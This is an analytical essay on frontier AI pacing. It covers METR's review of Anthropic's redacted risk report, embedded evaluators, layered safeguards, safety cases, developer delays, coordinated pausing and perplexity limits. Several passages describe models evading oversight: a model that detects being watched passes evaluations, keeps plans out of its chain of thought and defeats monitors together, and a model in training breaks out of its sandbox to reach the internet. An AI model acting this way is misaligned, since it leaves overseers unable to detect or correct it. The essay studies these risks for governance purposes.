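In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But in the private version, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using Anthropic's private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

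The public report therefore understated the acceleration. Anthropic's best guess really was below a factor of two, so the report wasn't plainly false. But a reader would have thought the company had ruled out a doubling, when it privately considered one plausible.

A small difference like this matters when a company's precautions depend on whether it has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a November comment quoted by thezvi, saying that from her reading of the acceleration report and Anthropic's policy, the company seems to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Calder would be similarly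 tempted to round down if it judged its own thresholds, and outsiders could catch it only if they saw the private figures.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before METR published it. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. METR could also share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

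Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

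The safety argument for redaction is serious here. Unlike a hospital's report on how a patient got an infection, which helps other hospitals prevent it, a developer's report on how it doubled its rate of progress helps its rivals do the same. But a company interested only in protecting its lead would make the same redactions and could give the same reason. Redaction also can't remove every danger of publishing. The headline figure alone might lead a rival to cut its testing, as teams do in some formal race models when they learn how strong their opponents are.

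According to Infobae, METR itself says readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. METR also says that much of the evidence they can't see had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Scripps News mentions some disagreement within METR's team. This ambiguity makes the reliance on METR's judgement matter more, because competent witnesses could report the same evidence differently. thezvi takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish, which may be true, but readers can't verify it.

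METR did what it could within these terms by including in its report a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing. Calder could go further by letting a second evaluator read the full version under the same secrecy terms, so that rivals would learn nothing new. If the second evaluator independently reached the same conclusion, readers would depend less on one team's judgement. thezvi supports a more forceful remedy, in which the US Congress would subpoena Anthropic to see the whole report.

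It is unclear which answer Anthropic would have wanted from METR. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might have liked to hear that its models were improving twice as fast, but regulators might have been alarmed. Letting METR publish an alarming conclusion is therefore some evidence of Anthropic's openness, but weaker evidence than if the conclusion could only have hurt the company.

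### Six evaluators with employee access

In his September essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that OpenAI promised a similar approach.

Anthropic had begun to carry out its promise by 15 October. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels:

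| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Anthropic has to approve |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

Evaluators at the first level get the least access and the least freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is working at this level as it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so it would need Anthropic's approval to publish a critical finding. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

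METR's embedded team has better terms than the team that studied acceleration, and McCandlish describes the two projects as separate. Anthropic can't veto the embedded team's publications, and it can redact only information in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. How much better these terms are depends on the categories. Infobae reports that Anthropic counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. If the categories cover such information, an embedded evaluator studying acceleration could again lose much of the same evidence.

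OpenAI ran its pilot before making its promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring, with access to code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site. The two organisations gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They expect more transparency next time. The pilot shows that OpenAI is willing to let outsiders examine its systems closely, but it doesn't yet show that OpenAI will let them report freely.

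Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

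Six people can probably still find repeated failures, though they could easily miss a single bad decision. Suppose Calder makes 200 risky decisions in a year and its evaluators have time to examine 20, chosen at random. If staff skip a required check in one decision out of ten, the evaluators have nearly a 90% chance of finding at least one example, but the chance falls to 10% if staff skip it only once. Random selection matters because Calder could otherwise steer its evaluators towards the decisions it handled well.

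### What evaluators can do without power to block

Unlike a bank regulator, METR can't order the companies it evaluates, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, to change what they do, so its influence depends on what other people do with its findings.

That influence is greatest when the company itself wants to fix the problem. For example, OpenAI had its own reason to make the repairs it reported after the pilot, since most of them presumably cost much less than another incident would have. But an evaluator that leaves after three weeks can't confirm the repairs or check what happens later, as embedded evaluators who stay could.

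Evaluators can also make it harder for a company to ignore its own promises. If Anthropic says it hasn't crossed a threshold and METR publicly disagrees, the company has to explain itself to staff, customers and governments. An evaluator that loses confidence in a company can leave and say publicly why, but it then loses its access and can't threaten to leave again.

None of this is likely to be enough when following the evaluators' advice would make the company fall behind its competitors. If evaluators told Calder that its new model needed six more months of study, its managers could publish the finding and proceed without waiting. A rival that had let no evaluators in would face no such criticism, so Calder's openness would also put it at a disadvantage.

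McCandlish's response to the acceleration report gives some idea of what publicity can and can't achieve. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including how it measures up to its safety policy, and take new steps to strengthen safety and security, but he did not promise to slow down.

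## Whether safeguards can replace slower, better understood development

If outside evaluators told Calder that its model needed six more months of study, its managers might reply that they can use it without fully understanding it because the safeguards will catch whatever goes wrong. This reply has some merit, since companies often sell products they only partly understand, and with most software this works well enough.

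### The substitution argument

Written out in full, the managers' argument is:

1. Each safeguard catches a large share of dangerous failures.
2. Together the safeguards catch nearly all of them.
3. People can correct whatever gets through before it does lasting damage.
4. Therefore Calder can deploy the model first and find out later why it behaves as it does.

Much like the second premise, OpenAI says that if one layer of its protections fails, the others help to prevent harm, limit it or raise an alarm. But it doesn't draw the managers' conclusion, and says its new safety requirements slow its releases. In another essay, OpenAI says it will keep looking for technical solutions and hold back further scaling where necessary, but that "broader interventions are required".

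The argument is strong for today's models. Even thezvi, a persistent critic of the AI companies, accepts that safeguards solve most of the safety problems of current systems in practice. Aviation is an encouraging precedent. Semafor's *View* notes that flying was very dangerous in the 1920s and became one of the safest ways to travel after decades of regulation and engineering. It adds that safety evaluations depend on knowledge from past mistakes, and that people who fear losing control of AI think it is the first technology too dangerous to learn about through mistakes.

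The first premise is reasonable for familiar problems, such as an ability that testers know how to look for. It is much weaker for a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. Even if every safeguard is good on its own, the second premise doesn't follow.

### When one cause defeats several layers

Suppose Calder's evaluations miss 10% of dangerous failures, its monitors miss 10%, and its limits on the model's permissions fail to contain 10%. If these misses are independent, 0.1% of dangerous failures (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three safeguards.

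Now suppose that in 5% of cases a common cause defeats all three layers, and that in the remaining 95% they fail independently, as before. The share that gets through is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

That is about fifty times as many failures, and the usual ways of improving a set of safeguards barely reduce it:

| Calder's safeguards | Share missed if layers are independent | Share missed with the common cause |
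|---|---|---|
| Three layers, each missing 10% | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| A fourth layer, also missing 10% | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| Three layers, each missing only 1% | 0.0001% | 5.0% |
| Three layers missing 10%, with the common cause half as frequent | 0.1% | 2.6% |

Calder could easily overlook the problem. If it tested each layer separately, it would find that each one misses 14.5% of failures, multiply the three rates, and conclude that only 0.3% of failures get past all of them. To find the true figure, it would have to test the layers together on failures that include the common cause.

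A model that can detect when it is being watched could undermine all three safeguards at once. It could pass the evaluations, keep incriminating plans out of its chain of thought and build up a clean record at each level of autonomy. Apollo Research (2026) warns that evaluation awareness and deception can compound in this way. Competition could also weaken all three safeguards together. Managers with a rival close behind might cut testing short, raise the monitor's threshold and widen the model's permissions to meet a single deadline.

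A developer may also have fewer working layers of safeguards than it thinks. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. But in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, it had only the sandbox and conventional security alerts. OpenAI has since concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

Safeguards worked better in a later incident. According to Business Today, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet in September 2026. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitoring caught another safeguard's failure, as layered safeguards are meant to do. But this is a single case reported by OpenAI itself, and a model that was hiding from the monitor would have been a harder test.

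Calder would therefore gain most from safeguards that fail for different reasons. A block on network connections works whether or not the model is honest, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning depends partly on that honesty. A model skilled enough to break into the systems that run both safeguards could still defeat them.

### What more time can provide

The third premise, that failures the safeguards miss can be corrected, can be true of a deleted file but not of a stolen password. Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try concerns the extreme case, where nobody would be left to correct the failure. A more ordinary problem is that Calder can often correct a failure without knowing what caused it, and the next model may then fail in a different way for the same reason.

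GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research could come from excessive caution or from a hidden motive, and each would need a different fix. To find out which is the cause, researchers may have to retrain versions of the model with one thing changed and see whether the behaviour disappears. That takes time, even if a monitor detects the problem quickly.

Time also helps with interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Today's internal probes are too inaccurate to certify a model, but better ones could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. This would add another layer and also make the common cause less frequent.

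The third use of time is to repair failures before they carry over to the next model. Suppose each new Calder model brings four serious new kinds of failure, and Calder's researchers can trace and repair one every 30 days. If Calder trains a new model every 90 days, they repair only three of the four each time, and after two years and eight models, eight kinds of failure remain. With 120 days between models, they can repair all four.

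Calder could get the same result by doing its research a third faster, perhaps by hiring more researchers. But spending more can save only some of the time, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

Delay alone provides none of this. In his September essay, Amodei writes that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because developers had no good use for the time. Models couldn't yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are an excellent source of evidence. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and used it for alignment research.

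That is a judgement by someone who runs an AI company, and he gives no estimate of how much the risk would fall. His reasoning about 2023 also raises a difficulty for his proposal. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in models more capable than today's, and delaying those models would delay research on the behaviour as well as the danger. Developers would probably benefit more from several shorter delays, each after a model that has shown them something new, than from one long delay now.

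They would also have to watch for overhang, the progress that builds up during a delay and arrives all at once afterwards. If chips and training methods keep improving while Calder waits, its next model could be a bigger jump than the one it postponed, and so harder to predict from its current model.

### For and against delay

One objection to waiting for understanding is that the wait might never end. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that mature risk management for AI could easily take decades. Assessments of nuclear plants concentrate on the limited set of risks that could damage the reactor core. AI could in principle automate anything a human mind can do, so the list of possible harms is far longer and vaguer. Karnofsky doubts that researchers can get well-grounded answers about some of these harms until systems that clearly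 pose them exist.

He therefore recommends that companies adopt rough if-then commitments quickly, find out what is wrong with them and keep revising them, much as they do with products. He suggests that critics focus less on the commitments' lack of rigour and more on whether companies revise them often and eventually answer the open questions.

An imperfect rule now can be better than a perfect one in twenty years, as Karnofsky argues. He wants the method of managing risk released early, but it doesn't follow that every model should be released early too. An if-then commitment can require a developer to wait. Developers can also loosen a rule when they revise it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

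People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are much more pessimistic about what developers can learn from experience. Barnett and Thiergart object that tests can't rule out dangerous abilities, and the same objection applies to monitoring and to granting autonomy after a clean record, because both also rely mostly on behaviour. A developer that uses them to make up for the weakness of its tests may be collecting the same evidence three times. On this view, adding more such safeguards doesn't justify going ahead, and a developer that can't defend its assumptions should stop.

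This is a strong argument about misalignment in very capable models. It is weaker against limits that don't require anyone to infer the model's goals, such as keeping it off the internet. And nobody knows when researchers will have a better kind of evidence, so a developer that stopped until then might never resume.

Delay would also mean that some people die whom AI could have saved. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay leads to 10 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.125 percentage points. If the worst AI could do was kill a million people, no reduction in risk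 would outweigh the deaths from delay. The disagreement about long delays is thus largely about whether the worst outcomes are realistic, and whether waiting makes them less likely.

The other common objection is that a cautious developer loses its lead to someone worse. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* attributes the US government's support for rapid development to the belief that America must outpace China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's proposal to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

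In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If so, slowing down for the year or two he would like could use up the whole American lead unless China slowed down too. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates.

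A developer's lead over its rivals is worth protecting if the main danger is what a rival would do with a powerful model. It does not protect anyone against a model that nobody can control, whoever builds it first. A lead does give the developer time to be more careful, but this only makes anyone safer if the developer eventually uses the time that way.

### Safety cases as a way to decide

Calder could wait until it had a convincing safety case instead of choosing a date. This would be a compromise between waiting for full understanding, which may never come, and trusting the safeguards. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that probably nobody could mathematically guarantee an AI system's safety in the real world. A safety case should still provide a clear argument that others can check, ideally with a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

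Google DeepMind published an ambitious example for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case claims that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, and it has two main steps:

- To cause severe harm this way, a model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is in) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
- Evaluations show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

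DeepMind's scheming inability safety case is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know the model's goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined it for about a day a week over three months. They praised it as unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses, but they also found large gaps.

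The case doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. It also doesn't specify whether "the model" includes tools, long-term memory and guardrails, or whether the "internal deployment" it covers means use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A misaligned model with access to Search or Android could do much more damage than one helping a small team.

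The reviewers also found counter-examples to the first step in accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

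Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's was well above it. Both incidents show that one change, accepted through the normal process, can cause enormous damage, though as accidents they don't show how often a deliberate attack would succeed. Knight Capital's incident lasted 45 minutes, less than the hour that OpenAI's two 30-minute limits allow for raising and checking an alert.

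An inability argument also holds only temporarily. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so developers are working to improve the same abilities that the model must lack for the argument to be valid. The reviewers want a safety case to specify which observations would invalidate it.

The reviewers also worry that a model in use today might weaken a company's safety systems without causing visible harm, either on purpose or because staff come to rely on it too much. A more capable successor could then exploit the weakness. They call this a precursor pathway. It is another way for several layers to fail together, and a case that examines only the current model could miss it.

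Some of the missing information may exist inside Google, since the reviewers worked mainly from published documents. They also couldn't tell whether Google used the case to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro or wrote it only as research. But a small part-time team found important faults because Google had written down its argument and published it.

OpenAI's proposal of September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, deals with an earlier stage, reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes its three parts:

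- **Alignment training.** Developers check training tasks for ways to cheat, penalise models that exploit them, and keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought.
- **Containment.** Developers use partly trained versions of the model to attack its own sandbox, then close the gaps they find.
- **Monitoring.** A live system alerts someone on call and can pause a run automatically. Transcripts go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

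These measures are sensible, and several respond directly to the Hugging Face attack. But most are safeguards, and a safety case also needs an argument that the safeguards are sufficient. The proposal doesn't cover internal or external deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi isn't sure the proposal would be enough but thinks it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

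OpenAI suggests tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress, which could slow development considerably. A threshold of 25% on Apollo's tests, for example, would have stopped GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 41%. If safety cases included this kind of rule, a developer would have to wait whenever its evidence became too weak, instead of being able to write a safety case for whatever it had already decided to do.

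### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety and security work isn't good enough by then. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

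The company has described some of how it is using the time. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work over several months and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has begun to require that its most sensitive models train and run only on computers with tightly restricted access, and it is reviewing its reinforcement learning tasks and pretraining data to improve alignment. The Straits Times reports that staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems.

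Most of this work strengthens safeguards, though the review of training tasks and data comes closer to the causes of misaligned behaviour. The 18,000 fixes are hard to judge without knowing how serious the issues were. OpenAI used its August pause similarly, training smaller models to study their behaviour and test its safeguards while its largest planned run was on hold, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes. At both companies, the delay and the safeguards depended on each other, because staff needed the time to build better protections.

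Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial in a race where leads last only months. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, so it now makes roughly as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in twelve. But small-scale research continued during the delay, so Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of progress.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed one of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

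The prospectus also makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for the November essay, but it doesn't show how much the delay hurt the company. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers got new models on schedule. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the six-week delay.

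### Fourteen days or ninety

The second measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants a law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He presents both as steps towards a speed limit that keeps people involved in building each generation of AI.

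How much this slows progress depends on how often a developer completes a new frontier model, and on how much it can do without the newest one. Suppose a generation normally takes 90 days. If capability research stops completely during a wait of *w* days, each generation takes 90 + *w* days, and progress slows by:

*w* / (90 + *w*)

In practice, researchers can keep working with the previous model. If they work at 80% of their usual speed during the wait, they lose only a fifth of it, and the slowdown is much smaller:

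| Waiting period | Days per generation if research stops | Slowdown if research stops | Slowdown if research continues at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 104 | 13% | 3% |
| 60 days | 150 | 40% | 12% |
| 90 days | 180 | 50% | 17% |

The 90-day generation is an assumption. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 48 days later. If a generation took 48 days and research stopped during the 14-day wait, progress would slow by about 23%. These two models may not be separate generations, though, since a developer can improve a model without pretraining a new one.

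How completely a wait between models stops capability research matters as much as how long the wait lasts. Calder's repair backlog disappeared once it had 120 days between models. Starting from 90 days, a 30-day wait is enough if research stops completely during the wait, but a 14-day wait isn't. If research continues at 80% speed, no wait is long enough, because Calder would finish the next model in about 113 days even if the wait lasted the whole time.

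These percentages leave out another benefit of the wait. Mynavi News reports that the wait is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before that model helps build the next one. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and in fourteen days a team could run long tests, read the results and try again. The exemption also lets safety researchers use the best model while capability researchers can't.

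That exemption carries a risk because security and alignment work is where a misaligned model could do the most to weaken the defences against its successors. Anthropic allows the exempt work only for models it has confirmed are safe to use internally, so it has to make that judgement before the 14 days of study are over.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait for each generation almost worthless. He supposes that once recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from a model it can no longer stop. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the total gain would be 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

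By the same arithmetic, the legal wait would provide 360 to 540 days, close to the lower end of the year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei's standard therefore supports Häggström's complaint about the voluntary version, though it doesn't establish that Anthropic should stop completely. Anthropic could learn from a 14-day trial how to run a longer wait. But it hasn't adopted the 60 to 90 days on its own, and if it did, a rival that kept using its newest models immediately would gain on it with every generation.

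Some people who want less regulation oppose the legal version. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in check. Le Pogam also expects the rules to favour companies that can afford many lawyers. Tech Trenches similarly argues that Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion, can absorb a 90-day wait much more easily than a smaller company trying to catch up.

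Under both versions, someone has to decide what counts as capability research. If a new model speeds up the software that runs Anthropic's safety experiments, the same software may also speed up training. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides this for itself, and that Amodei doesn't promise in his essay that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of the work that used the new model.

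Anthropic could answer much of this criticism without revealing secrets to its rivals. It already restricts access to the computers that run its most sensitive models, so it could block capability teams from using a new model until the wait ends. METR's embedded staff could then inspect the access logs and a random sample of the exempt projects, and report publicly whether Anthropic had kept to the rule.

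## How coordination among developers and states changes the need for safeguards

Anthropic's 14-day wait puts it at a disadvantage because its rivals don't have to wait. If a common rule made every developer wait, each could use the time for safety without falling behind.

The extra time would leave fewer failures for the safeguards to catch. Suppose Calder's models produce 40 dangerous failures a year and 5% of them, or two, get past all the safeguards. If slower development lets researchers fix the causes of half the failures before the next model, only one a year will get through the same safeguards.

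A common rule also creates new work for evaluators and monitors. Calder will probably keep to the rule only if it can find out whether its rival does. Someone therefore has to test both companies' models in the same way and check how the companies use their computers. These tests and checks have to work even if a company or a model is trying to evade them.

Coordination would leave some dangers unchanged. Criminals can misuse existing models, developers outside the agreement can keep developing models, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

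### When a promise to be careful is stable

Calder and its rival each have to choose between working carefully and working fast. Say the market for their models is worth $10 billion. If they choose the same pace, they split it equally. If only one is fast, it takes 8 and leaves the other 2. Each fast developer also brings an independent risk of a disaster that destroys the whole market. Calder's expected payoffs, in billions of dollars, depend on the size of that risk:

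| | 10% risk per fast developer | 40% risk per fast developer |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5 | 5 |
| Calder fast, rival careful | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Calder careful, rival fast | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Both fast | 4.05 | 1.8 |

At a 10% risk, Calder does better by going fast whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both go fast and earn 4.05, although each would have earned 5 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be careful won't last because each side gains by breaking it.

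At a 40% risk, Calder does better by matching its rival. Mutual caution and mutual haste are now both stable, so Calder will be careful only if it trusts its rival to be careful too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In this example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 37.5%. Above 60%, Calder should be careful even if its rival isn't.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate. Four correspond to rows of the table: a high payoff when both developers are careful, a small gain from exploiting a careful rival, a small loss from being exploited, and a low payoff when both are fast. The fifth is trust that the other developer will cooperate.

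The managers base their choices on their estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. If tests convince both companies that the risk is 40% when they had assumed 10%, they will find an agreement much easier to keep. An alarming test result can help developers coordinate even if it doesn't put an upper bound on the risk, but a falsely reassuring result can break up an agreement that was working.

Verification can make caution stable even at the lower risk. Suppose inspectors have a probability *i* of catching a company that secretly goes fast, early enough for the other company to speed up as well. At a 10% risk, the cheat can expect:

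7.2 × (1 − *i*) + 4.05 × *i*

The expected payoff from cheating falls below 5, the payoff for honesty, once *i*, the share of cheats that inspectors catch, is above about 70%. If a company that gets caught also pays a fine of 2, inspectors need to catch only about 43%. So verification can make honesty the better choice for a company even when it is far from guaranteed to catch cheating.

If each quarterly inspection has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, there is a 34% chance of at least one false report within two years. A company that believes such a report may abandon an agreement that its rival was keeping.

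### Pausing together

In 2023, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a scheme that would tie such an agreement to capability tests. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model turns out to have a sufficiently dangerous capability, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
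3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, protects it against theft, investigates why it has the capability and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume once they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

Calder would have less reason to avoid looking for danger under this scheme, because its rival would have to pause too and Calder could test thoroughly while keeping its lead. If Calder had promised to pause alone, it could lose first place by testing thoroughly. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical cyber capability and restricted its work, while its competitors carried on. The scheme would have required those competitors to pause any similar models.

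Alaga and Schuett leave others to define "similar", and a lot depends on that definition. They suggest that models could be similar in architecture, size, training data or computing power. Calder's rival could easily argue that its model differs in at least one of these, and would have a strong commercial reason to. They also leave open how dangerous a capability has to be to trigger a pause. They want a high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but not so high that dangerous models get through.

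If one developer's test result could pause the whole industry, false alarms would do more harm than they do now. Suppose five developers each test a new model every quarter, and each test has a 5% chance of finding a danger that isn't there. The chance that at least one of them stops the industry by mistake would be 23% each quarter, or about once every 13 months. A coordinated pause therefore requires more accurate tests than a company needs for its own decisions.

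Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers sign an agreement to pause under certain conditions.
- Developers all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model it tests is too dangerous.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause.

If coordination is voluntary, nobody can force a developer to test or to stop. Companies could make cheating riskier by protecting whistleblowers or letting an outside body read documents and interview staff. A binding contract would allow developers to sue one another, and a law could impose fines. A single auditor would make results easier to compare, but if its tests missed a danger, they would miss it at every company.

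Competition law is another obstacle, and Alaga and Schuett single it out as one any such scheme must overcome. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. If Calder and its rival agreed to keep their new models off the market for six months, they would be doing what a cartel does, even if their reason was safety. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party could help with some of these concerns, since each developer would deal with the auditor instead of its competitors. A law that required the pause should remove most of the problem, because the companies would not need to make an agreement with each other.

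### Measuring the frontier

Developers can't keep to an agreed limit unless they can measure how close they are to it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. *ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause* lists several possible limits. Governments could freeze every company at its current capability level, let laggards catch up with the leader but go no further, ban specific dangerous capabilities, or cap the number of chips one organisation may hold.

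Chips are the easiest of these to count, but a cap on chips gets weaker as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years a fixed cap allows the equivalent of nine times as much computing as it did at the start. Capability tests track the danger more closely, but a developer that wants to stay below a threshold has a reason not to draw out its model's full ability, and few outsiders could tell if it held back.

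OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a different measure on 22 November 2026. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score about 0.69, and lower scores are better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports these figures, which OpenAI measured on unseen parts of its own code:

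| | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone goes past it, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Under such a rule, a developer with poor monitoring would have to wait, whereas now it can go ahead and hope that its other safeguards are enough.

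Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure, and Pachocki names several himself. Developers use different training data and test sets, so their scores aren't comparable. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models, so a perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of it.

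Developers could also cheat by building a capable model that predicts ordinary text badly and so looks weaker than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. They still think a limit on perplexity would be good, though less good than other ways of pacing, and that it could be part of a larger set of rules. That seems right, because outsiders can check a model's perplexity more easily than a developer's own judgement that its safety case is sound.

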